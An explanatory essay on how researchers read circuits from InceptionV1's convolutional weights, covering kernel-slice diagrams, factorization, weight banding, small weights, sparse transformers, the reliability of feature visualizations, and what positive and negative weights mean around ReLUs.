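# Reading circuits directly from convolutional weights in InceptionV1

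## InceptionV1, its convolution weights and the features they connect

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a neural network from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2020 and 2021, researchers mostly at OpenAI published a series of articles about it, called "Circuits", in the online journal Distill. They wanted to know what each neuron in the network detects and how. To find out how, they studied the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. Training had set these numbers automatically, and nobody had designed them to make sense. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared reading the weights to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. As far as they knew, no one outside the project had mapped the weights between hidden layers (those between the input image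 and the final answer) to meaningful algorithms.

A neural network alternates between weighted sums, which are easy to analyse, and nonlinear steps, which are harder. To simplify the arithmetic, the readings in the articles often leave out some of the nonlinear steps. This affects some readings more than others, and telling which ones requires a fairly exact picture of what happens between one layer of InceptionV1 and the next.

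### The network and its layers

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues designed InceptionV1 for the 2014 ImageNet challenge, which supplied about 1.2 million training photographs, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). Their entry averaged the predictions of seven versions of the network over 144 crops of each photograph. It won with a top-five error rate of 6.67%, the share of photographs whose correct category was not among the five highest-ranked predictions. A single version with a single crop had an error rate of 10.07%.

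Interpretability researchers were drawn to InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, for reasons other than its accuracy. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an earlier Distill article, used it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. This creates a selection effect, since a method that works on a network picked for its legibility may work less well on others.

Most of the readings concern the first five layers, which the circuits researchers call "early vision". The table lists each layer by its name in the Circuits articles, with its width from the 2014 paper and the nonlinear steps between it and the next layer.

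| Layer | Neurons | Computed by | Steps before the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 convolution on the image | ReLU, max pooling, local response normalization |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 convolution | ReLU |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 convolution | ReLU, local response normalization, max pooling |
| mixed3a | 256 | four parallel branches | ReLU |
| mixed3b | 480 | four parallel branches | ReLU, max pooling |

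The five widths add up to 1,056 neurons. The whole network has about 10,000 by the circuits researchers' count.

### How a convolution computes a neuron

A convolutional layer turns one stack of grids into another. For each photograph, mixed3a outputs 256 grids of 28×28 numbers. Each grid is a channel, and the Circuits articles call a channel a neuron because the same weights compute its value at every position in the image. The numbers in the grid are the neuron's activations. One photograph produces about 200,000 activations in mixed3a, but there are only 256 neurons to explain.

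For neuron k at position (x, y), with a convolution that moves one position at a time, the computation is:

z_k(x, y) = b_k + Σ_c Σ_u,v W(u, v, c, k) · a_c(x + u, y + v)

a_k(x, y) = max(0, z_k(x, y))

a_c is the activation of neuron c in the previous layer, and (u, v) is an offset from the current position. In a 3×3 convolution, u and v each run from −1 to 1. The bias b_k is a constant. The sum z_k is the pre-activation, and the second line is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The neuron's gate is open when the pre-activation is positive and shut otherwise.

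The weights W form a four-dimensional array, with two dimensions for the offset, one for the input neuron and one for the output neuron. For any pair of input and output neurons, the weights form a small grid called a kernel slice, with one number for each offset. Kernel slices are the basic objects that the circuits researchers looked at. The layer conv2d2 takes 64 inputs to 192 outputs with a 3×3 convolution, so it has 12,288 kernel slices of nine numbers each.

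The first layer's inputs are the red, green and blue values of the image, so its weights can be displayed as small colour pictures, and papers on vision models often show them this way. In every later layer the inputs are other neurons, so a kernel slice is hard to interpret without knowing what its input neuron detects.

A 5×5 slice of weights can hold a shape much larger than five pixels across. The 28×28 grid of mixed3a covers a photograph 224 pixels wide, so one step on the grid is eight pixels, and each activation already summarises a patch of the image around it. Neurons in mixed3b with 5×5 kernels can therefore respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

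### Branches and bottlenecks

From mixed3a on, each layer has four parallel branches that take the same input. The first applies a 1×1 convolution. The second and third also start with a 1×1 convolution, then apply a 3×3 and a 5×5 convolution, respectively. The fourth applies max pooling and then a 1×1 convolution. The layer concatenates the channels from all four branches. In mixed3b, the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 neurons, respectively.

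The 1×1 convolution in front of a larger one is a bottleneck that Szegedy and colleagues added to save computation. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, it reduces mixed3a's 256 neurons to 32 channels, and the 5×5 convolution computes 96 neurons from those. Together the two convolutions use about 85,000 weights, while a direct 5×5 convolution would use 614,400.

The saving makes the network harder to read, because the model file contains no single weight between a neuron of mixed3a and a neuron in that branch, only two arrays with a ReLU between them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the opening article of the series, multiplied the two arrays together and displayed the product, noting that this "technically does ignore one ReLU non-linearity". Reading even a connection between neighbouring layers can therefore involve an approximation.

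### Pooling and normalization

Szegedy and colleagues applied a ReLU after every convolution, including the bottlenecks. They also used max pooling, which slides a 3×3 window over each channel and keeps only the largest of the nine activations. They placed it after conv2d0, conv2d2 and mixed3b, and inside the fourth branch of every mixed layer. Max pooling is nonlinear because the position of the maximum varies between images.

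The 2014 paper's summary of the architecture omits local response normalization, but working copies of the network include it. The GoogLeNet definition file hosted by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, applies it twice, after the first pooling and after the 3×3 convolution that corresponds to conv2d2. The operation divides each activation by a number that grows with the activations of neighbouring channels at the same position. In the formula documented by the software library Chainer, the divisor is (k + α·S)^β, where S is the sum of the squared activations over those channels.

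The model file behind Lucid, a visualization library for this network, sets k = 2, α = 0.0001 and β = 0.5 in the second normalization step. With these values the divisor stays close to 1.41 while the activations are small, and it rises to 2 only when S reaches 20,000. If S stayed well below that level, the step would amount to a fixed rescaling, and ignoring it would not change the relative sizes of the weights. It would still be unwise to assume that the step has no effect. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found that small errors in the normalization of a later copy of the model significantly changed the model's behaviour. The GitHub user who submitted the correction, liv0617 (2024), in *fix parameters for LocalResponseNorm0 and LocalResponseNorm1*, plotted the curve-detecting neurons with both sets of constants. The plots matched the published ones with the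 right constants and were very different with the wrong ones. This did not test leaving the normalization out of a calculation, but it does show that downstream neurons are sensitive to this step.

Within early vision, then, only the step from conv2d1 to conv2d2 has nothing but a plain ReLU on every path.

### Neurons, features and the pictures that stand for them

A feature is a property of the image that a neuron responds to, such as a curve in a certain orientation or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues defined the term slightly more broadly, with a feature corresponding to a direction, meaning a linear combination of neurons in one layer. A single neuron is the simplest case, and the articles mostly dealt with single neurons.

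The group relied heavily on feature visualization to find out what a neuron detects. The procedure starts from an arbitrary image, computes how each pixel should change to raise the neuron's activation, changes the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats. The resulting image activates the neuron strongly, and everything in it is there because it raised the activation.

Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, give the example of neuron 409 in layer mixed4b. The photographs that excite it most show dogs' heads, but the neuron could also be detecting snouts, or a fur texture that only occurs on heads. Its feature visualization contains a snout, eyes and fur in a global arrangement, which favours the explanation that it detects dogs' heads.

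The articles then used these images as names. A small picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409". It works like a variable name in a program, and can likewise be wrong or incomplete.

Some neurons respond to more than one kind of feature. Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no shared property that would explain this. They called such neurons polysemantic and thought that they arise when a network stores features across shared neurons, which they called superposition. Polysemantic neurons make weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one kernel slice stands for 25 possible relations, which can't be separated using the slice alone. Four years later, Gorton called polysemantic neurons a major limitation of the original project.

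### The claims of the Circuits thread

*Zoom In*, published on March 10, 2020, makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that people can understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

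Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They modelled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was that curve detectors and a few other simple features had appeared in several architectures.

The weight readings must support the second claim. The article defines a circuit as a part of the network consisting of some features and the weights between them. Two single neurons are connected by their kernel slice, and two directions n₁ and n₂ are connected by n₁Wn₂ᵀ, which combines the weights in the proportions that the directions specify.

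Olah and colleagues argue that the study of circuits is rigorous because statements about small circuits are falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when its weights change. Predicting these changes is a better standard than plausibility, but an article that only displays weights has not yet met it.

The programme is somewhat circular. Olah's slides divide reverse engineering into understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights between them, because the weights make no sense without the neurons. Yet three of the seven arguments in *Zoom In* for the curve detectors rely on the weights: how earlier neurons produce the detector, how later neurons use it, and whether a hand-written imitation behaves the same way. The other four (feature visualizations, photographs that excite the neuron, synthetic curves, and rotated images) do not depend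 on the weights, so they provide independent evidence of what the neuron detects. When a neuron has been examined only briefly, a reading of its weights and a guess at its meaning can end up supporting each other without such evidence.

The later articles covered particular cases, starting in 2020 with an overview of early vision and *Curve Detectors*, and then an article on equivariance, the tendency of networks to learn rotated or mirrored copies of the same feature. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* came out on January 27, 2021. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) reverse engineered the curve detectors from the weights. *Visualizing Weights*, which explained the methods used in the earlier articles, appeared on February 4. Two articles on larger-scale structure followed, one about how neurons group into branches and one about banded patterns in the weights of the last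 layers.

Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. That is some 845 of the 1,056 early vision neurons, so coverage of everything after mixed3b would have been about a quarter. The main layers in the 2014 paper have 5,808 neurons and the bottlenecks add 1,472, so the figure of 10,000 must include other units, perhaps those of the two auxiliary classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attached during training. "Quite well" was also the group's own judgement, and the group wrote whole articles about some neurons but spent only a few minutes on others. The work remains unfinished. In April 2025, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* still listed understanding the network at a zoomed-out scale as future work.

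### Weights, activations, gradients and ablations

Interpretability papers report several quantities that all sound like measures of how much neuron A matters to neuron B. Only the weight from A to B is the same for every photograph, and the others depend on which photograph the network is given. An activation is how strongly a neuron responds to the photograph. A gradient is the rate at which B would change if A changed very slightly. An ablation effect is the change that setting A to zero causes in B or in the network's final output.

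To see how much these can differ, suppose B has a bias of −1 and receives a weight of 0.5 from both A and a third neuron, C.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from A to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation of A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation of C | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pre-activation of B | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Activation of B | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gradient of B with respect to A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
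| Drop in B after ablating A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In image 1, A adds 2 to B's pre-activation, but ablating A lowers B's activation by only 1 because the ReLU keeps it from going below zero. A has the same activation in images 2 and 3, but it affects B only in image 3, where C has opened the gate.

Weights are appealing because they can be studied without choosing images. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later study of a different kind of network, calls them the most natural global components of a network, since they describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. In a ReLU network, this direct effect is on the second unit's pre-activation. The weight gives that effect exactly for any image, but the ReLU then determines how much of it reaches the rest of the network.

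Unlike reading the weights, ablation measures a feature's effect on the network's behavior with nonlinear steps included, but only on the images the experimenter picks. Olah's slides report that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The same ablation might have had almost no effect on photographs of only left-facing animals.

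## Displaying the weights between adjacent layers

Each weight needs to be read only once, but a neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 6,400 of them when the bottleneck is multiplied out, 25 for each of mixed3a's 256 neurons. *Visualizing Weights* presents several ways to display an array like this. All of them discard or compress much of the array, and they differ in what information they lose.

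### Diagrams of kernel slices

The basic diagram covers one output neuron at a time. The first step is to measure how strongly each input neuron c connects to the output neuron k, using the L2 norm of the kernel slice between them:

‖W_c‖ = √( Σ_u,v W(u, v, c, k)² )

The circuits researchers kept the inputs with the largest norms and drew each slice as a small grid, with positive and negative weights in different colours. They then put feature visualizations of the input and output neurons at the two ends of each connection.

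Because the norm squares the weights, positive and negative ones don't cancel. A 3×3 slice with four weights of 0.5, four of −0.5 and a zero in the middle sums to zero, but its norm is 1.41, so it ranks high. This is sensible because such a slice can detect a feature that is present on one side and absent from the other. A slice of nine weights of 0.3 has a norm of only 0.9, though it would have the larger effect if the input neuron were equally active at all nine positions.

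In an example from Olah and colleagues, the 5×5 slice from an early curve detector to a later one in the same orientation contains a curved line of positive weights, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. They interpret this as the later neuron detecting a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. When the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that better matches the early detector. Summarizing the connection as a single number would hide this spatial pattern.

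The drawing is less literal for neurons in the pooling branch. Max pooling comes before a 1×1 convolution in that branch, so each input neuron has only one weight, which the researchers drew nine times to fill the pooling window. If the weight is 0.5 and the activation is 1 at all nine positions, reading the drawing literally gives a contribution of 4.5, but the network adds only 0.5 because max pooling keeps only the largest activation.

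A more general problem is that the ranking depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying a mixed3a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten would make its activations ten times larger, since max(0, 10z) = 10·max(0, z). Dividing its outgoing weights by ten would then leave the output of every mixed3b neuron unchanged, but the rescaled neuron would fall far down the ranking. An input with small weights and large activations can therefore matter more than one at the top of the diagram.

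To guard against cherry-picking, the group also published an interactive version for early vision that lets readers open any neuron and see its 50 strongest connections on either side. For a neuron in mixed3b, this view still omits 206 of the 256 inputs.

Several slices for one neuron fit side by side. When two families of neurons interact, the slices between them fit into a grid, with a row for each neuron in one family and a column for each in the other. *Visualizing Weights* does this for curve detectors. A grid makes it easy to see whether the pattern of weights rotates as the preferred orientation changes, which no single slice can show. But the researcher has to choose the families first, and the group described its own families as ad hoc. The grid also omits strong inputs from outside the chosen family.

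### One picture for each position

A researcher can also divide the array by position instead of by input neuron. At each offset (u, v), the output neuron has one weight for every input neuron, and together these weights define a direction in the previous layer. Feature visualization works on directions as well as on single neurons. Optimizing an image to maximize the weighted sum Σ_c W(u, v, c, k)·a_c produces a picture of what the weights at that offset jointly respond to. A neuron with a 5×5 kernel therefore has 25 pictures, regardless of how many input neurons it has.

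The published example is a neuron that detects cars. The pictures for the upper positions show windows and those for the lower positions show wheels, so a reader can see the layout of a car at a glance. The method also uses every weight at a position, including the small ones that a diagram of the strongest slices leaves out.

This optimization is less informative when a neuron responds to several features at one position. If a neuron has equally large weights to a snout detector and a wheel detector at the same offset, an image of either one gives a high sum, and the optimizer may produce just one of them or a mixture. *Visualizing Weights* warns about this for polysemantic neurons and for neurons that respond to several forms of one thing. Inhibition is also hard to see because the optimizer avoids anything with a negative weight, so the finished image doesn't show it.

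### Reducing the input channels to three factors

A third approach groups the input neurons. It uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. For one output neuron, the approximation is:

W(u, v, c) ≈ Σ_f S_f(u, v) · H_f(c)

Each factor f represents a group of input neurons. Its channel part H_f lists how much each neuron belongs to the group, and its spatial part S_f gives the group's shared weights at each position. Ordinary NMF requires both parts to be non-negative. The circuits researchers used a one-sided version, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* defines as having a positive channel part and a spatial part of either sign. The neurons in a group therefore act alike, and the group can excite the output neuron at one position and inhibit it at another.

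Suppose a small car detector looks at three positions and has four inputs, two of which detect windows and two of which detect wheels.

| Position | Window A | Window B | Wheel A | Wheel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bottom | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Window B always has half the weight of window A, and wheel B half the weight of wheel A. Two factors therefore reproduce the table exactly:

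| | Channel part | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window factor | 1 × window A + 0.5 × window B | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Wheel factor | 1 × wheel A + 0.5 × wheel B | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

To recover the weight of window B at the bottom, multiply −0.4 by 0.5, which gives −0.2.

Real weights are less tidy. If that weight were 0.1 instead of −0.2, no two factors could reproduce the whole table. The factors above would still give −0.2, which is off by 0.3 and has the wrong sign, and a reader who saw only the factors wouldn't know that window B was an exception.

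With three factors, the spatial parts can serve as the red, green and blue channels of one small colour image. For a 5×5 neuron with 256 inputs, the factors replace 6,400 weights with 75 spatial numbers and 768 channel numbers, and the image shows only the 75 spatial numbers. *Visualizing Weights* recommends this as a quick first look and shows ten neurons from mixed4d, whose weights have clear spatial structure. The colours don't identify the input neurons involved, so the image reveals little about what the neuron does. To find out, a researcher can make a feature visualization of each factor and list the neurons that contribute most to it. The group used this approach to reduce the inputs of the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, to two factors.

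One drawback of factors is that they don't align with the ReLUs, which the network applies to each neuron separately. Suppose a factor combines two window neurons, A with weight 1 and B with weight 0.5, and their pre-activations are 2 and −4. The ReLU sets B to 0, so the factor's value is 2 + 0.5·0 = 2. Treating the factor as a single neuron would mean combining the pre-activations first, which gives 2 − 2 = 0 and wrongly suggests that the factor is off. If the factorization is accurate, replacing neurons with factors is harmless when reading the step from their activations to the next neuron, but it causes errors when the reading continues back to an earlier layer.

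A factor can also be polysemantic. When the researchers apply the basic method to a boundary detector, one factor contains frequency detectors for both directions of change, which makes the factor hard to analyse. If each output neuron has its own factors, the readings can't be combined into a larger description until someone converts the factors back into neurons.

### Weight banding

The three-colour display led to an unplanned discovery when Ludwig Schubert, one of the circuits researchers, noticed that the weights in InceptionV1's last convolutional layers formed horizontal stripes in neuron after neuron. He thought the stripes were a bug. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found the same stripes in the last convolutional layers of ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet, an older network.

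The stripes mean that a neuron distinguishes between higher and lower positions but hardly between left and right. Petrov and colleagues suspected that this compensates for the global average pooling at the end of the network, which replaces each channel's grid with its mean and discards information about position. AlexNet has no such step, and its final layers can treat each position differently.

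Petrov and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified network that reliably produced the stripes. Training it on photographs rotated by 90 degrees turned the stripes vertical, so the pattern comes from the photographs rather than a numerical fault. Removing the global average pooling eliminated the stripes, but the new network also had 49 times as many parameters in its fully connected layer and overfitted. When they averaged only along the rows, which preserves vertical position, the stripes vanished from the last layer and appeared in the one before it. This surprised them, and compensation doesn't obviously explain it.

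They then retrained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 with the same two changes. Rotating the photographs worked in all three, but removing the pooling left VGG19's stripes largely intact. The stripes are therefore more firmly linked to the photographs than to pooling. Whatever their cause, the display revealed a property of a whole layer that would be difficult to spot in individual slices.

### The tail of small weights

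Diagrams of the strongest slices omit most connections. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that there tends to be a long tail of small weights, that reading them all becomes impractical, and that nobody knows how much they matter. Olah and colleagues likewise acknowledged that they didn't understand the role of the curve detectors' many smaller weights.

Small weights can add up. If a neuron has six inputs of weight 1 and 250 inputs of weight 0.1, all with activation 1, the large weights contribute 6 and the small ones contribute 25. If the small weights had random signs, they would typically contribute only about 1.6, positive or negative. Whether the small weights matter also depends on which inputs tend to be active together, which the weights alone don't show.

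In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) tested how well the size of a weight indicates its importance. For 60 neurons in each of several networks, including AlexNet and a version of Inception, they removed kernel slices from all the layers leading up to the neuron. They then measured how well its responses to 2,000 photographs correlated with the original ones. Keeping the slices with the largest weights preserved the responses less well than keeping those with the highest scores on measures that also use gradients. One of these measures, ActGrad, multiplies the activation that passes through a slice by the neuron's gradient with respect to that activation. Rescaling a neuron as described above changes the norm but not this product.

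The same experiments partly justify ignoring most of the tail. For one neuron in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, Hamblin and colleagues built a close approximation from 13 of the 12,864 slices that lead to it. Other neurons deteriorated quickly as slices were removed. A short list of connections can be nearly complete or badly incomplete depending on the neuron, and a reader can't tell which from a diagram of the weights.

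Large weights can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes in a one-layer language model. Some of the largest weights had almost no effect on the model's output.

### Training networks without the tail

*Visualizing Weights* expresses the hope that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, would make the problem much smaller, but calls it speculative whether findings from such networks would carry over to ordinary ones.

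OpenAI researchers tried this in November 2025 with language models instead of image classifiers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

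They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when the rest was held at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary dense model with the same overall prediction error.

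The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to print in full. One neuron detects a quotation mark, a second records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the 9 that matter for this task are a sizeable share. Gao and colleagues thought someone could find this circuit from the weights alone.

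Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict a model's mistakes. The circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and that stray brackets in an earlier comment would inflate it, and the model made both of the expected mistakes. This test comes closer than a labelled diagram to the standard of prediction that Olah and colleagues set for circuits. The circuit is a less encouraging case for reading weights without data, because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

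These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. A circuit can also be small and readable but wrong. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results and presented evidence that the extracted circuits don't match what the full model computes.

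InceptionV1 is a dense network, so none of this shortens its tail. Gao and colleagues did try to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training linear maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type then made the dense model much more likely to output the other type of mark. They described this work as preliminary, and both models had only four layers.

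### Whether the labels can be trusted

Even a complete diagram would depend on the images used to label its neurons. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined whether feature visualizations are reliable, partly using InceptionV1.

They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show anything. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. Add a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. Then add three more units, where k is a very large number:

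B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

A = max(0, B + C)

When the input is a photograph, B is zero and A equals F, so A responds to feathers. During feature visualization, C is zero and A equals D, so the optimizer produces a picture of a donut. The classifier can easily distinguish the two cases because the optimizer starts from random noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, and could make each unit's visualization show another unit's picture or the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

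In a second network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 units in a layer have nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy. They did this by adding filters that are inactive on photographs and turn on only at the much higher activations that feature visualization reaches, so this time they needed no classifier.

Nobody tampered with the InceptionV1 that the circuits researchers studied, and someone reading the weights would notice the first trick fairly easily, since k appears as an enormous weight. The more relevant experiment, by Geirhos and colleagues, used an unmodified InceptionV1. For each category, they compared the activations caused by photographs with those caused by the visualization of that category's output unit. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and two photographs of different categories score 0. Through roughly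 the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, which means that a visualization of a cat activated those layers about as differently from a cat photograph as a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

They concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence for the labels in a weight diagram of early vision, because the experiment tested only units in the last layer, whose visualizations pass through the whole network. A curve detector in mixed3b is only a few layers from the image, and its visualization might well activate the earlier layers in much the same way as a photograph of a curve. That would need to be tested, and this experiment didn't test it.

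Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on feature visualization that applies to neural networks in general. Feature visualization looks for the input that maximizes a function, but we can infer little about a function's other values from where it is largest. For example, two neurons can have the same best image, a curve, while one of them also responds to cat whiskers at 90% of full strength. For any rule that predicts a neuron's responses from its best and worst images, there is a function with the same two images on which the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that typical neurons are this hard to predict.

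They advise using feature visualizations to explore rather than confirm, and always combining them with other evidence, such as photographs that activate the neuron. The circuits researchers did this for the neurons they studied most closely. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, for instance, generates several different visualizations of a neuron at once to look for a second kind of response, then checks photographs and measures the neuron's response to artificial patterns.

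Errors in the labels also accumulate. If each label independently has a 90% chance of being right, a diagram with six inputs and one output has only a 48% chance of having all seven right. Readers should therefore check which labels have evidence beyond the picture, particularly the output neuron's, since it affects the reading of every slice.

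## What a positive or negative weight means before and after a ReLU

Even when every label in a weight diagram is right, the reader still has to interpret the colours that mark weights as positive or negative. According to Olah and colleagues, the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at a position with a positive weight and inhibits it when it fires at a position with a negative weight. For a direct weight, this rule is exact for the later neuron's pre-activation but less dependable for its output.

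### The effect on the pre-activation

At each position, an input neuron adds its activation times the weight to the later neuron's pre-activation. The activation has passed through a ReLU, so it is never negative, and the product is either zero or has the same sign as the weight. Activations stay non-negative after max pooling, which takes the largest of nine values, and after local response normalization, which only divides by a positive number.

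The rule fails in conv2d0 because its inputs are pixel values, which are usually shifted so that their average is near zero. This makes dark pixels negative, so a negative weight on a dark pixel raises the pre-activation.

The rule also applies only when the input neuron fires, since an input that is off contributes nothing. A negative weight from a red detector therefore means that red lowers the pre-activation, not that the absence of red raises it.

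### The effect on the output

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, and its pre-activation is z = A − 1.5B − 0.4.

| A | B | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.9 | 0 |

Turning B on always lowers the pre-activation by 1.5. With A on, this reduces the output from 0.6 to 0, and with A off, the output is 0 either way, so the neuron behaves like "A and not B".

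The ReLU also limits the size of the effect, as it does for ablation. B could lower the output by the full 1.5 only if A were at least 1.9.

Excitation and inhibition therefore have asymmetric effects. A strong enough positive input can make the ReLU's output positive on its own, but a negative input has no effect on the output unless the bias or other inputs would otherwise have made it positive.

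### How the bias changes the logic

A diagram of kernel slices doesn't show the bias, which can change what the neuron computes. The table gives the outputs of a neuron whose two inputs are each 0 or 1.

| Both weights | Bias | Neither input on | One on | Both on | Behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A OR B |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A AND B |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | NOT (A OR B) |
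| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | NOT (A AND B) |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | always off |

The OR neuron and the AND neuron would have identical weight diagrams. Knowing the bias isn't quite enough to tell them apart, because real activations aren't limited to 0 and 1. An input that reaches 2 turns on the "AND" neuron by itself. To call a neuron an AND, a researcher also needs to know how strongly its inputs fire in practice.

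Olah and colleagues report finding circuits in InceptionV1 that implement AND, OR and XOR (one or the other but not both). A single ReLU neuron can't compute XOR. With weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, it would have to be on for each input alone, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. It would also have to be off when neither input is on, so b ≤ 0. Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the neuron would be on when both inputs are on, when it should be off.

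Two neurons that each have one positive and one negative weight solve the problem. One computes max(0, A − B), the other computes max(0, B − A), and a third adds the results. The left- and right-facing dog-head detectors, which inhibit each other, work somewhat like this.

Any such scheme needs some negative weights. In *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, Wang, Powell and colleagues (2023) proved that without them, there are functions that networks can't approximate, whatever their size, if their activation functions never decrease, such as the ReLU. XOR is one example. If all weights are positive or zero, raising an input can never lower any later activation, but XOR has to fall when the second input turns on while the first is on. Negative biases don't help, since they only shift thresholds.

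### The black-and-white detectors in mixed3a

Mixed3a has nine neurons that distinguish black and white from colour, whereas colour detectors in the earlier layers mostly compare a colour with its near-opposite, such as blue with yellow. Researchers published the circuit of one of the nine, in which almost all the large weights are negative, and summarized it roughly as NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...).

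Those negative weights explain why colour turns the neuron off, but something else must raise its pre-activation above zero when no colour is present. If all its weights were negative and its bias were zero or negative, its pre-activation could never be positive. The neuron could have a positive bias, or positive weights from inputs that respond to black-and-white patterns. Those positive weights might each be too small to stand out in the diagram.

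These two possibilities would produce different detectors. Let C be the activation of a colour detector and T the activation of a neuron that responds to any texture.

| Image | T | C | Output of max(0, 0.5 − C) | Output of max(0, 0.7T − C − 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank grey | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Black-and-white texture | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coloured texture | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron computes "no colour", while the second computes "texture and no colour" and so stays off for a blank grey wall. Both have a large negative weight from the colour detector, so the published interpretation fits either. Checking the bias and testing the neuron on plain grey images would help decide between them.

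A positive bias is plausible because the GoogLeNet definition file hosted by MIT CSAIL initializes the biases in mixed3a's 3×3 branch to 0.2 and exempts them from weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training. Training can still push a bias in either direction, so the final bias may not be positive.

The architecture also complicates what the weights mean. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found all nine detectors in mixed3a's 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. They calculated a probability of less than one in 100 million that this would happen by chance. In this branch, a bottleneck of 16 channels sits between conv2d2 and the detectors, so the weights in the diagram are products of two weights with a ReLU between them.

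The bottleneck could supply the missing excitation. Suppose one of its channels has a positive bias and negative weights from colour detectors. The channel would be active when no colour is present and could excite the black-and-white detector through a positive weight. The product of the two weights would be negative, as in the diagram. But colour would act only by removing this excitation, and once the channel reached zero, more colour would have no effect through it. So for these neurons, even the effect on the pre-activation can depend on the bottleneck's ReLU, which the diagram leaves out.

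### Negative weights that make a neuron more specific

Most neurons in early vision have large positive and negative weights, and the negative ones often narrow what the neuron responds to. According to the credits of *Zoom In*, Gabriel Goh discovered this use of negative weights, which was the first circuit motif that Olah and colleagues found.

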